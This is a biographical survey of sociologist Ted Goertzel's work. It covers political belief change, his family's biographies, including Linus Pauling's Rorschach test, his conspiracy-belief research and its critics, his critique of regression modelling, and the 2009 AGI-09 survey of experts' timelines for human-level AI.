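# Ted Goertzel: the Rutgers–Camden sociologist and his work on AI forecasting

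## Career, political sociology and the books written with his family

Ted Goertzel (born 1942) is an American sociologist and a retired professor at Rutgers University–Camden in southern New Jersey. Social scientists know him mainly for a 1994 study of belief in conspiracy theories. Readers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to know him for a survey he ran in 2009 with his son Ben Goertzel and the risk researcher Seth Baum. They asked AI specialists when machines would match human abilities, and published one of the first academic papers on that question. For most of his career, though, he wrote about why people hold the political beliefs they do, about Brazil, and, with his parents and later his son, about the lives of famous people.

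Goertzel entered Antioch College in Ohio in 1959, at 16, and earned a BA in 1964. He then earned an MA (1966) and a PhD (1970) at Washington University in St. Louis, and spent two years in Brazil researching his thesis on Brazilian students' attitudes to politics and education. He taught first at the University of Oregon and then at Rutgers–Camden, and has retired from Rutgers, according to *Ted Goertzel's Home Page*.

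Goertzel (1992) gives the main account of his early years in *Confessions of a Turncoat and Remembrance of a True Believer*, the opening chapter of a book on political belief, which treats his own life as one of its cases. His parents were Quaker pacifists. His father, the psychologist Victor Goertzel, had grown up among Communists, and in 1931 a Los Angeles high school expelled him after his youth group printed a leaflet defending the Soviet Union. Victor later broke with the Communists, partly over Stalin's trials of the old Bolsheviks. Ted refused to pledge allegiance to the flag at school, spent a night in jail over a demonstration against the one segregated barber shop in Antioch's home town, and in St. Louis joined Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left. He noticed only much later how closely his life had resembled his father's, "almost as if our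 lives were following the same script."

### Albert Szymanski and the radical sociologists

Goertzel met Albert Szymanski, a Marxist finishing a doctorate at Columbia, at the 1969 meetings of the American Sociological Association. Szymanski brought him into a caucus of young radicals. Goertzel (1988) recalls in *Albert Szymanski*, a memoir for the journal *Critical Sociology*, that the caucus had missed the deadline for a resolution against the Vietnam War. The rules allowed late resolutions on the death of a colleague, so the caucus proposed a tribute to Ho Chi Minh, who had died that week.

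Oregon soon hired Szymanski. He brought a newsletter, *The Insurgent Sociologist*, which he and Goertzel turned into a journal with a group of graduate students. They paid for it by showing films on campus and mailed it free to anyone who had signed a list at an annual meeting. The journal was later renamed *Critical Sociology*.

Goertzel published *Political Society* in 1976. Three years later, he and Szymanski published *Sociology: Class, Consciousness, and Contradictions*, an introductory textbook written from an openly Marxist standpoint, with chapters on the corporate economy, the capitalist state, imperialism and revolution. The views in it were chiefly Szymanski's. Goertzel describes himself in those years as a "wishy washy social democrat" working with a staunch Leninist who even defended the Polish government against the Solidarity movement. He admired Szymanski's willingness to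 take up subjects that embarrassed the left, such as human rights in the Soviet Union, and to make the best Marxist case he could with facts from mainstream specialists. In time Goertzel found the textbook awkward to use in his classes and was glad when it went out of print.

### *Turncoats and True Believers*

The two friends' later lives gave Goertzel the problem for *Turncoats and True Believers* (1992): why one of two men of the same age and trade had left a movement they shared when the other could not. In Goertzel's telling, evidence alone did not decide the matter. He had taken his politics first from his parents and then from his friends. When the pacifist student group he belonged to faded, he followed the others into a more radical one, adjusting his convictions to stay with them. He then had doubts for years without breaking with socialism. On a visit to China in 1983, he heard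 people describe what they had suffered in the Cultural Revolution, and this weakened his belief in it. He still called himself a socialist, because he belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America, where he could do so while believing in democracy and a mixed economy. At one of that group's meetings in Philadelphia, a speaker showed a slide connected with a bridge that guerrillas in El Salvador had blown up. Goertzel asked whether the local people might resent losing it, and went on asking questions. At the end of the evening a fellow member remarked that Goertzel used to be a socialist, and he realised that this was true. Goertzel thinks that leaving Oregon had helped, because among new people he could change his mind without conceding anything to old opponents.

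Szymanski met the same disappointments and found a reason to wait after each one. He believed that students who resisted his arguments would understand them years later, when a crisis came, and he called this the "lazy dog effect." When the crisis did not come, he began to expect a nuclear war, after which the left could take power. He took his own life at 43. Goertzel suggests that Szymanski had put too much of himself into Marxism to admit that it had failed, and that wavering would have meant giving in to a father who had never understood his politics. But Goertzel adds that the depression may have had a chemical origin, and that it is impossible to be certain which of these was decisive.

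The rest of the book extends the comparison to well-known figures, including Winston Churchill, Bertrand Russell, Betty Friedan, Hitler, Ayn Rand and Mikhail Gorbachev. Goertzel sorts them by "ideological script," roughly a pattern of belief and commitment that runs through a person's life and often begins in the family. Publishers Weekly's review of *Turncoats and True Believers* (1992) lists nine types: Skeptics, Doves, Hawks, Utopians, Survivors, Protestors, Committed, Authoritarians and Pragmatists. Goertzel saw himself as a protestor with a good deal of the survivor and the skeptic mixed in, and Szymanski as a protestor with a much stronger commitment script.

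The scheme puts these two very different men in the same type, which shows its weakness. The reviewer found the lines between the types muddy and the whole system unsatisfying. Goertzel also assigned scripts to people whose lives he already knew, so his labels could hardly turn out to be wrong. To test the scheme properly, a researcher would have to classify young activists and compare the labels with their lives thirty years later.

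The opening chapter includes a small survey that is perhaps more telling than the portraits. Goertzel sent a questionnaire to 128 members of his college class, and only three people reported no change of opinion on any of fourteen attitude items. Some change of mind was evidently normal in that generation, though the answers depend on people correctly remembering what they used to think.

### Two Brazilian presidents

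Goertzel wrote again about Brazil, the country he had studied for his thesis, in *Fernando Henrique Cardoso: Reinventing Democracy in Brazil* (1999). Cardoso, a fellow sociologist, was an obvious subject for him. Cardoso had made his name on the left with a theory of how poor countries come to depend on rich ones, then carried out market reforms as president from 1995.

His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was a former metalworker and union leader who moved towards the centre before he won office. Goertzel wrote two books about him, *Brazil's Lula: The Most Popular Politician on Earth* (2011) and *Brazil's Lula: Rise and Fall of an Icon* (2018). The titles reflect the change in Lula's fortunes. He left the presidency at the end of 2010 with very high approval ratings, and in April 2018 he went to prison after a conviction for corruption. The second title is now out of date too, since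 Brazil's Supreme Court annulled his convictions in 2021 and he won the presidency again in 2022.

Goertzel's home page also lists shorter pieces, including a 2007 article on José Genoino, a politician in Lula's Workers' Party. Its title describes his move from guerrilla to "Socialist Lite." Another piece is about corruption in the party's government. Like Goertzel, all three politicians gave up much of their early radicalism, but they did so in public and while governing a large country.

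### The family books

Ted Goertzel's parents, Victor and Mildred, published *Cradles of Eminence* in 1962. They collected biographies of many accomplished people and looked for patterns in their childhoods. Ted and Ariel Felton joined them for *Three Hundred Eminent Personalities* (1978), subtitled *A Psychosocial Analysis of the Famous*. After both parents had died, Ted and Ariel M.W. Hansen updated *Cradles of Eminence* for a second edition, published in 2003.

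The method is good at finding patterns but poor at explaining them. Biographies of famous people may show that many did badly at school, but they cannot show that this helps anyone become famous, because there are no biographies of the children who had the same start and stayed obscure to compare them with.

*Linus Pauling: A Life in Science and Politics* (1995) is the family's biography of the American chemist who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1954 and the peace prize for 1962, for his campaign against nuclear testing. In old age Pauling promoted huge medicinal doses of vitamin C. In *Analyzing Pauling's Personality*, Goertzel (1996) describes how the book came about. His parents began it in 1962 as admirers, with help from Pauling, who edited their drafts on his childhood. They wanted to write about his personality and Pauling wanted more about his science, so they put the manuscript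 aside. By the time they returned to it, they had become more critical of Pauling because of the vitamin campaign and his treatment of a colleague, Arthur Robinson, whom they had come to know. They asked Ted to help. In 1991, with Pauling ill and his parents' health failing, the family agreed that Ted should rewrite the whole book. His training in statistics was useful for the disputes over vitamins and health.

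Ted Goertzel turned to his son Ben for the chapters on Pauling's science. Ben, a mathematician and cognitive scientist, was then a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. Hachette Book Group's author page for *Ted Goertzel* lists Ben's early books, including *The Structure of Intelligence* and *Chaotic Logic*. Ben later became one of the best-known advocates of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, as people do. His web page on *Linus Pauling* describes the biography as mainly his grandparents' book, which his father helped them finish. This gives Ted a smaller share in the book than his own account does.

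Goertzel looks for patterns in the Pauling book too. He compares Pauling with a list of traits that the psychologist Bernice Eiduson had found in creative scientists: they were gifted children who were not very close to their families, often had absent fathers, took refuge in reading and puzzles, became intellectual rebels and married women who ran the home. He thinks the list fits Pauling remarkably well, but Pauling was one of the scientists Eiduson had studied, so the fit proves less than it seems to.

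Reviewers disagreed about how well the book covers the science. Davenport (1996), in *Pauling*, a review for *Physics Today*, called the summary of early twentieth-century physics "pedestrian" and the treatment of Pauling's chemistry inadequate. He also complained of garbled names and thought the book's value lay in its social and political parts. Gregg Sapp, in a *Library Journal* review that AbeBooks reprints, thought the book's greatest virtue was its lucid account of the science. Davenport was an emeritus professor of chemistry, so he is probably the better guide on this point.

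The critics also disagreed about the biography's fairness. The New York Review of Books judged it somewhat less objective than Thomas Hager's *Force of Nature*, which appeared in the same year, but Sapp thought it was the less subjective of the two. Publishers Weekly called *Linus Pauling* definitive. The Goertzels had interviewed Robinson many times, and Davenport thought their sympathy for him influenced their view of Pauling's character.

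### Pauling's inkblots

The oddest part of the book is an appendix on Pauling's Rorschach test. In this test, a psychologist shows someone ten inkblot cards and asks what each might be. In the standard procedure, as The Psychologist describes it, the examiner then asks where on the blot the person saw each image and what made it look like that. Anne Roe had given Pauling the test for *The Making of a Scientist*, her 1953 study of scientists' personalities, and he authorised her to pass the record to Goertzel's parents. Pauling finished the cards in 29 minutes, giving images as fast as Roe could write them down. He saw a sine curve, Dalí's watches, a cow lying down and Madagascar.

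Victor had used the Rorschach in his own doctoral research and distrusted it, and the parents never had Pauling's answers interpreted. Their son decided to try, and he describes the procedure in *Probing Pauling's Personality with the Rorschach Ink Blot Test* (Goertzel, 1995). He first asked a colleague, Michael Wogan, to interpret the answers, which Wogan knew were Pauling's. To check Wogan's interpretation, he wrote to 22 specialists who had published on the test and asked them to interpret the answers blind, knowing only the subject's age and sex, and seven agreed.

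The seven were fairly close on some things. Several described a bright, self-absorbed man who handled feelings intellectually. But they also found a great deal of illness. Clifford DeCato's computer program printed a suicide warning, and DeCato himself thought schizophrenia was possible. Paul Lerner saw a once exceptional mind in decline and a risk of suicide. John Exner, who had created the scoring system behind DeCato's program, thought other people would regard the man as "crazy." Pauling had never needed psychiatric treatment, and he won his first Nobel Prize the year after Roe's book came out.

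Two of the seven readings were milder. Vincent Nunno found none of the features that usually accompany a diagnosis of mental disorder, and warned that a test based on an idea of normality is poorly suited to exceptional people. Eric Zillmer described a complex and capable man whose judgement could fail him in emotional situations. Goertzel thought Zillmer's reading was the most useful of the seven.

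Goertzel compared the scoring sheets of DeCato and Zillmer and found that their scores hardly differed, and that the software had produced nearly identical reports for both men. Their disagreement came from how they interpreted those reports. DeCato kept close to the report when he wrote his interpretation, while Zillmer treated it as a set of guesses to weigh against his general impression.

It was not an ideal trial of the test. Lilienfeld (2005) notes that the early Rorschach was criticized for lacking standard procedures and norms from the general population, and that Exner's system, which was meant to provide them, dates only from the 1970s. Roe tested Pauling about two decades before that, and several of the experts could not always tell which part of a blot he was describing. Goertzel rightly warns against judging the Rorschach from one case, and adds that highly creative people often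 score like people with schizophrenia without being ill.

The exercise adds very little evidence about Pauling. Goertzel's final portrait kept only the points that the biographical record already supported. He preferred Zillmer's reading because it matched his own impression of Pauling, and Zillmer then helped him prepare the portrait, so their agreement confirms nothing. Goertzel partly recognizes this. When he told the experts who the subject was, DeCato wrote back with many matches between his blind analysis and Pauling's life, and Goertzel remarked that fortune tellers can do something similar by picking up cues from their clients. The experts, working blind, could not know which of their statements were wrong. A year later Goertzel concluded that the test could not be "definitive in any way," though it might suggest ideas that a biographer would otherwise miss.

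The best idea in the portrait comes from Pauling's career and doesn't depend on the inkblot evidence. Goertzel says Pauling thought in two different ways. In chemistry he had many ideas, tested them against data and threw out the bad ones. In politics and nutrition he grew attached to an idea, collected evidence for it and took criticism as personal hostility. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper by Charles Moertel that went against vitamin C as a cancer treatment, Pauling called it fraud, consulted lawyers and accused the journal of a "conspiracy to suppress the truth." He was just as intelligent in politics and nutrition as in chemistry, but on Goertzel's account he had come to need a particular answer more.

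## Research on conspiracy belief and the test of statistical models

Many Americans in the early 1990s suspected conspiracies far larger than the one Pauling saw at a medical journal. Oliver Stone's film *JFK* had revived interest in the Kennedy assassination, and in a 1992 *New York Times* poll only 10% of respondents thought Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone. Historians had long written about conspiracy theories, but hardly anyone had measured how many people believed them, or whether the same people tended to believe several. Goertzel (1994) investigated both questions in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, an article in the journal *Political Psychology*.

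### The New Jersey survey

In April 1992, students in a university research methods class telephoned 348 randomly selected residents of Burlington, Camden and Gloucester counties in southwestern New Jersey. They interviewed extra people from the poor, largely minority city of Camden, and Goertzel weighted the percentages to match the region, according to his typescript of *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*. The sample included 211 white, 74 Black and 44 Hispanic respondents.

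The interviewers first asked about Kennedy's assassination, which 69% of respondents attributed to a conspiracy and 14% to a lone gunman. They then read out nine other theories and asked people to rate each one from "definitely true" to "definitely false."

| Theory | Definitely true | Probably true |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and Bush conspired with Iran to delay the release of American hostages until after the 1980 elections | 16% | 39% |
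| The Japanese are conspiring to destroy the American economy | 16% | 30% |
| The FBI had a part in the assassination of Martin Luther King | 9% | 33% |
| The Air Force is hiding evidence of visits by flying saucers | 12% | 29% |
| Anita Hill belonged to an organised conspiracy against Judge Clarence Thomas | 10% | 22% |
| The government deliberately put drugs into inner-city communities | 7% | 14% |
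| A government laboratory deliberately created the AIDS virus | 5% | 10% |
| The government deliberately spread AIDS among homosexuals | 3% | 8% |
| The government deliberately spread AIDS among Black people | 4% | 6% |

Only about 6% of respondents thought none of the ten theories was even probably true. But most believers chose "probably," and interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so the figures include many guesses.

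Goertzel combined the ten answers into one scale and tested what correlated with a high score. Of the attitudes he measured, anomia, a sense that society's norms have broken down, had the strongest correlation with conspiracy belief, at 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He measured anomia with three statements: that ordinary people's lives are getting worse, that having children is hardly fair to them with the world as it is, and that few public officials care about the average man. The correlation was 0.37 for distrust of the police, neighbours and relatives, and 0.21 for fear of losing one's job. Gender, education and occupation made no significant difference to the overall score. The anomia and trust scales were imprecise, with internal consistencies of 0.49 and 0.57, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

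Black respondents averaged 3.3 on the five-point belief scale, Hispanic respondents 2.8 and white respondents 2.5. Among Black respondents, 68% thought the FBI had been involved in King's death, 62% that the government had put drugs into Black communities and 31% that it had spread AIDS there, each with a margin of error of about 11 points. The choice of theories explains only part of the gap. Several of them have Black victims, but minority respondents were also more likely to believe the theories about the hostages and the Japanese. Race made no difference to belief in the theories about Kennedy and flying saucers. Younger respondents believed in the theories slightly more than older ones, but when Goertzel put all these factors into one regression, only minority status, anomia and distrust remained significant, while age and job insecurity did not.

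Later researchers mostly took up a different result, that people who believed one theory were more likely to believe others. For example, belief that the FBI was involved in King's death had a correlation of 0.34 with belief in the hostage plot. Goertzel then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a common dimension behind many answers, and the main factor accounted for 37.8% of the variance. He considered this strong support for a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, which is a little generous. Three of the ten theories were near-duplicates about AIDS, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with one another, and they must have raised the percentage. Some other pairs were barely correlated, such as flying saucers and the Japanese plot, at 0.03.

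### Monological belief systems

To explain why the beliefs went together, Goertzel distinguished "monological" belief systems, which ignore their context, from "dialogical" ones, which respond to it. He credits the distinction to his son Ben's work on cognition. In *Chaotic Logic*, Ben Goertzel (1994) traces his own interest in the problem to his father. In 1991 Ted was writing *Turncoats and True Believers* and wanted a test that would separate ideological thinking from rational thinking. He considered whether ideologues rely on analogy, or answer critics by citing hallowed texts such as the Bible or *Das Kapital*. Neither test worked, because logical reasoning also needs analogies and citing such texts is only a symptom of ideological thinking. Ted finished his book without a formal theory, and Ben kept working on one.

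Ben's model starts with the beliefs A₁ to Aₙ in one person's mind. The number cᵢⱼ is how much a stronger belief in Aᵢ would strengthen belief in Aⱼ, and it is negative if the first belief weakens the second. The coherence of the set is roughly the sum of all these effects, and *Chaotic Logic* calls any set with a positive sum a belief system. The definition does not depend on logic, since two beliefs that contradict each other can still strengthen each other in someone's mind.

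By this definition Newtonian physics is also a belief system, and Ben thinks intelligence probably needs such systems. Unlike a monological system, a dialogical one explains different new events differently, and each explanation relates to the event itself. A monological system survives mainly because its beliefs keep supporting one another.

Goertzel applied this idea to conspiracy theories. Suppose someone already believes that a certain group was behind several past disasters, and treats each of those beliefs as evidence for the others. When a new disaster happens, the believer can blame the group because it supposedly caused the earlier ones, without needing any facts about the new disaster. The new belief then makes the next accusation easier to accept.

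Goertzel did not think that everyone who suspects a conspiracy reasons this way. The Watergate conspiracy was real, and some theorists collect evidence that can prove them wrong. His example was David Brock, whose book argued that Anita Hill's allegations against Clarence Thomas were part of a plot. Goertzel called Brock's argument less monological than those of many of Hill's defenders, because it dealt with the facts of the case, which other writers could dispute. Brock later disowned the book, which illustrates that evidence can be detailed enough to check and still be bad.

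Goertzel admitted that the survey couldn't show which respondents were monological. He said a full test would require following people over time to see whether a change in one belief changed the others. He also suggested in-depth interviews and studies of conspiracy literature, where monological thinkers should defend a claim about one case by citing others.

### The objections

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen thinks Goertzel conflated believing several conspiracy theories with ignoring evidence. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, accepts that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe another, but finds nothing wrong with that. Someone who knows that al-Qaeda bombed American embassies has a reason to suspect it of the next attack. Goertzel himself had said that the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with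 syphilis untreated for decades, predisposed Black Americans to suspect a plot behind AIDS. Hagen replies that it should have made them more suspicious, even if the suspicion was wrong. Goertzel's survey did not measure whether believers ignore evidence, which is the damaging part of the monological idea.

This is correct about the survey, and Ben's model supports it, since beliefs in the model can support one another in both good and bad belief systems. Hagen also cites the psychologists Robbie Sutton and Karen Douglas, who found no evidence that conspiracy theorists are generally closed to facts. They note that websites about the September 11 attacks are full of claims about the melting point of steel and how the buildings fell. Goertzel's category of dialogical conspiracy theories allows for such people. But Hagen makes too much of their diligence, because a person can collect facts for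 years and keep only the ones that fit, as Goertzel thought Pauling had done with vitamin C.

A different objection concerns the list of theories. For *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2021) asked 2,023 Americans about 20 theories in March 2020 and mapped the answers, placing theories close together when people tended to answer them alike. A map with one dimension fit poorly, scoring 0.246 on a measure where 0 is a perfect fit, while a map with two dimensions scored 0.074. One of the two dimensions correlated with party and ideology, and the other with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy and with acceptance of political violence. The two dimensions were unrelated to each other. A second survey that October, with several new theories, produced broadly similar results.

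Enders and his co-authors conclude that findings about conspiracy believers depend heavily on which theories researchers ask about. Goertzel's figures show the same thing. The correlation between minority status and belief was 0.55 for the theory about drugs and practically zero for the one about flying saucers, so a list with more theories about saucers and fewer about drugs would have made race look much less important. Still, two dimensions are very few for 20 such different theories, so the beliefs do seem to be organised, though less simply than Goertzel's single tendency suggests.

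Belief may also depend more on circumstances than on any lasting habit of mind. In *Is Belief in Conspiracy Theories Pathological?*, Radnitz and Underwood (2015) gave people an invented news article designed to make them suspect a conspiracy. They varied whether readers had been made anxious, what readers learned about the supposed conspirator, and how many victims there were and how identifiable they were. They found that both situational triggers and small details of the story could produce suspicion in ordinary people. Suspecting someone in an invented article is very different from believing for thirty years that the CIA killed Kennedy. Such an experiment can explain how a suspicion starts, but not why the same people hold several such suspicions.

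Recent evidence from Europe also suggests that circumstances affect conspiracy belief. In *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge*, López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo (2025) analysed a survey of 37,079 people. Those who distrusted scientists or knew less science were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. Goertzel had similarly found more conspiracy belief among distrustful respondents. But people with the same distrust or lack of knowledge believed less if they lived in a more democratic country. Democracies also differ from other countries in wealth and schooling, so democracy may not explain the whole difference.

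### Dead and alive

The monological idea became most famous through a 2012 study by Michael Wood, Douglas and Sutton that seemed to take it to an absurd extreme. They reported that the more people agreed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they agreed that someone had murdered her. They found the same pattern for the claims that Osama bin Laden was still alive and that he was already dead when American forces reached him. Many writers concluded that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions. Ben's definition allows for this, since contradictory beliefs can support each other if both rest on a deeper distrust of the authorities.

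Hagen pointed out that people who strongly rejected both theories could produce this kind of correlation even if nobody believed either one. Average agreement that Diana had faked her death was only 1.52 on a seven-point scale.

The psychologists van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) tested this in four studies with 7,641 participants, reported in *Just Dead, Not Alive*. In the first study, 796 people in Britain said whether they believed the official account of each of eight topics, and then how far they agreed with two contradictory conspiracy theories about it. Across the whole sample, belief in one theory correlated positively with belief in the other for all eight topics. Among people who rejected the official account, the correlation was clearly positive for only one topic, a supposed cure for cancer. People who doubted that Hitler had killed himself mostly believed either that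 he escaped to Argentina or that the Russians murdered him, but not both (a correlation of −0.64).

A larger Dutch study had more mixed results. Among people who rejected the official account, contradictory theories about climate change had a correlation of 0.33, and those about COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks had correlations of 0.11. Theories about Hitler's death were again negatively correlated. When the researchers pooled their four studies, the correlation among such people was negative overall, mainly because of cases in which the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. Some individuals may well believe contradictions, but the famous correlation is poor evidence that conspiracy theorists in general do.

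Van Prooijen suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally* that people who reject every theory may also inflate the correlations between unrelated ones. In Goertzel's 1994 survey, about half of the respondents called each of the three AIDS theories "definitely false," so shared disbelief probably accounts for much of the correlation among those theories. It explains the link between the hostage and King theories less easily, because many respondents believed each one. The correlations are real, but they reflect the answers of people who trust official accounts as much as those of people who don't.

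Goertzel returned to the subject in two essays for wider audiences. In *Conspiracy Theories in Science*, published in *EMBO reports* in 2010, he discussed claims that HIV does not cause AIDS, that global warming is a hoax and that vaccines are unsafe, and warned that these claims were already harming public health and environmental policy. *The Conspiracy Meme*, published in *The Skeptical Inquirer* in 2011, treats the conspiracy theory as a meme, an idea that people copy from one another. It spreads partly because it is easy to use: someone with little evidence can put scientists on the defensive, and can replace each alleged fact that scientists refute with another. This explanation is more modest than his 1994 one, and perhaps better, because a person can pick up a style of argument without having a closed mind about everything else.

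### Why a regression must predict

In 1994 Goertzel used path analysis, a method that infers causes from correlations, and called minority status and anomia the strongest "determinants" of conspiracy belief. Eight years later, in *Myths of Murder and Multiple Regression* (Goertzel, 2002), he argued that this whole family of methods produces junk science when researchers draw policy conclusions from models that have never predicted anything.

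Multiple regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant. A simple model of murder might look like this:

murder rate = a + b₁ × (factor of interest) + b₂ × (unemployment) + b₃ × (police numbers) + error

The researcher uses past data to find the values of a and the b's that fit best, and reads b₁ as the effect of the factor of interest. This would work if the model included every important cause and measured each one well, but no model does. The researcher also chooses which years, places and other factors to include, and different choices can change b₁ or even reverse its sign.

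One of Goertzel's examples is John Lott's argument, based on data from every American county, that laws making it easy to carry a concealed gun reduce murder. Dan Black and Daniel Nagin took Florida out of the data and could no longer detect an effect on murder or rape. Goertzel found the more basic problem that none of the very large urban counties, where a great many of the murders happened, had such a law. Lott was therefore largely comparing rural states with cities in the middle of a crack epidemic. He replied that he had controlled for population size, but no statistical control could show what the law would have done in New York.

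Goertzel's remedy is to test models by their predictions. Researchers can build a model on data from one period or place and then check whether it predicts better than chance in another. His own 1994 regression was never tested this way, but researchers have repeatedly confirmed in new samples the simpler finding that belief in one conspiracy theory goes with belief in others.

### Abortion and the fall in crime

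The economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt proposed that the Supreme Court's nationwide legalisation of abortion in 1973 led to the fall in American crime in the 1990s. They argued that fewer unwanted children were born as a result, that such children were more likely than others to become criminals, and that crime therefore fell when the smaller generation reached its late teens. Crime began to fall earlier in the few states that had legalised abortion around 1970, and it fell further in states with high abortion rates.

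Goertzel objected that abortion was legalised only once. Some states did so earlier than others, which gave Donohue and Levitt some variation, but all the states were going through the same period of history, when much else was affecting murder. The most obvious other influence was crack, which drove murder up in the late 1980s and whose decline helped bring it down again. Donohue and Levitt compared the beginning and end of a twelve-year span, so they missed most of that rise and fall, as the criminologist James Fox complained. Goertzel thought a valid test would need at least a few dozen such historical experiences.

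Goertzel had drafted a sentence predicting that another analyst would soon use the same data to reach a different conclusion. Within days he read in a newspaper that Lott and John Whitley had done so. They concluded that legal abortion had raised the murder rate by between 0.5 and 7%.

Donohue and Levitt had, however, made the kind of forecast Goertzel wanted. In the 2001 published version of their paper, they predicted that legal abortion would keep reducing crime by about 1% a year for two decades, other things being equal. In 2019 they ran much the same regressions on data up to 2014. The estimated effect was larger than before in almost every version, and they estimated that abortion had reduced crime by roughly 20% between 1997 and 2014.

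Critics had already found serious faults in the original work. Christopher Foote and Christopher Goetz showed that a programming error had left out a set of controls for changes within each state, and that the effect largely disappeared when they restored the controls and counted arrests per person. Donohue and Levitt answered with a better measure of abortion, which brought much of the effect back. The economist Ted Joyce thought Donohue and Levitt had mistaken the effects of crack for those of abortion.

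The new results still count in Donohue and Levitt's favour. A pattern that came only from fiddling with the old data should have faded in the new data, but this one grew. However, the later study relies on the same legalisation and the same differences between states. If states such as New York and California had high abortion rates and also had other reasons for crime to keep falling, the forecast could come true even if legalised abortion did not reduce crime. Goertzel's predictive test is good at exposing models that merely fit the past, but it is much weaker at detecting a hidden cause that persists into the future.

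### Comparing a few cases closely

Goertzel's distrust of large models led him to small-N comparison, the close study of a few cases. He drew an example from older research on the death penalty. Thorsten Sellin graphed murder rates in different states and found little or no difference between those with the death penalty and those without. Isaac Ehrlich then used a far more elaborate model to claim that each execution prevented eight murders, but within a year or two other economists had used equally elaborate models to find no effect. Goertzel thought Sellin had been right. He returned to the subject in a 2008 article on "econometric distortions" for *Critical Sociology*, the journal he had helped to start.

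His main study of this kind on crime is *Homicide Booms and Busts: A Small-N Comparative Historical Study*, which Goertzel wrote with Ekaterina Shohat, Tulio Kahn, Andre Zanetic and Dmitriy Bogoyavlenskiy for the journal *Homicide Studies*. The study's cases are periods in which murder rises steeply and then falls. There are too few cases for a good regression, but a researcher can learn the history of each one: when the rise began, what the police and government did, and whether the fall started before or after they acted.

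Such a comparison can help test the abortion theory. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, murder fell by about two thirds in the decade after 1999, although abortion remained illegal there in most circumstances. Murder can therefore fall sharply where abortion is mostly illegal, but legal abortion may still have contributed to the fall in the United States, where the causes may have been different. With only a handful of cases, several explanations will usually fit, and a researcher who already knows the outcomes can pick a favourite as easily as an econometrician can. Small-N comparison makes that choice easier for others to see and dispute, but its conclusions also need testing on new cases.

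## The 2009 survey of experts on human-level AI

Goertzel had urged researchers to make predictions that others could check, and in 2009 he helped collect some about AI. He came to the subject indirectly. In July 2002 he spoke to the World Future Society, an association for people interested in forecasting, but his topic was September 11 as a turning point in history. At Rutgers he taught courses on Cyberspace and Society for several years. He taught one of them, on Singularity Studies, with his son Ben, according to their *Call for Book Chapters*, a notice from about the beginning of 2013. The Singularity is a supposed future point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes very fast. The notice doesn't date the course, which may have come after the survey.

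The third member of the team, Seth Baum, was a doctoral student in geography at Pennsylvania State University. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists earlier degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, and a 2012 doctorate with a dissertation on climate change assessment. In 2011 he co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies extreme risks to humanity. On his *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (Baum, 2010), he describes the survey as research he did with both Goertzels in 2009 and 2010.

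### The questionnaire

Ted Goertzel and two co-authors surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the second international conference on artificial general intelligence, in the Washington DC area in March 2009. They published the highlights in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and the full results in a journal paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

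The survey used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities and ranges for an uncertain quantity. Most of its method came from a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked climate scientists how strongly particles in the air affect the Earth's temperature. Someone who answers only "2040" may be nearly certain or guessing, so the AGI-09 respondents gave a best guess for each milestone and also the years by which they thought the chance of reaching it would be 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%.

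Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, by being taken for a human in a text conversation; solving problems as well as a third grader, aged about eight or nine; doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize; and going beyond the human level. They dated each milestone twice, first with funding as it was and then with $100 billion a year for AGI research. *AGI-09 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, notes that some copies of the questionnaire misprinted the $100 billion as $1 billion.

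The Turing test milestone was also ambiguous, because the questionnaire did not specify how long the conversation should last. Respondents who asked were told to imagine an hour rather than five minutes, since a simple chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter test. Those who did not ask may have had an easier test in mind.

Eleven of the 21 experts worked or studied at universities, and six of those were PhD students. Another six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The last two were an administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

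### What the respondents expected

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, but opinions varied widely. In a blog post about the magazine article, Elhefnawy (2010) counted 15 respondents who expected a pass by the 2040s, and noted that many answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. Seven expected machines to produce Nobel-quality work within 20 years, according to destinyland's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot.

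Nobody thought superhuman intelligence would arrive before the other milestones, but respondents disagreed about the order of the other three. Several thought passing for human in conversation would be harder for a machine than winning a Nobel Prize, because it would have to seem bored, distracted and irrational, and hide whatever it does better than people. Another respondent pointed out that a program might pass third-grade exams through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child.

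One respondent discussed the results in a 2010 post on his blog with the same title as the article. He found it odd that 42% expected AI to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years when only 38% expected it to reach third-grade ability in the same period. He suspected that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that had fooled some of its users, had led people to underestimate the test's difficulty. However, in a group of 21, those percentages represent nine people and eight, a difference of one.

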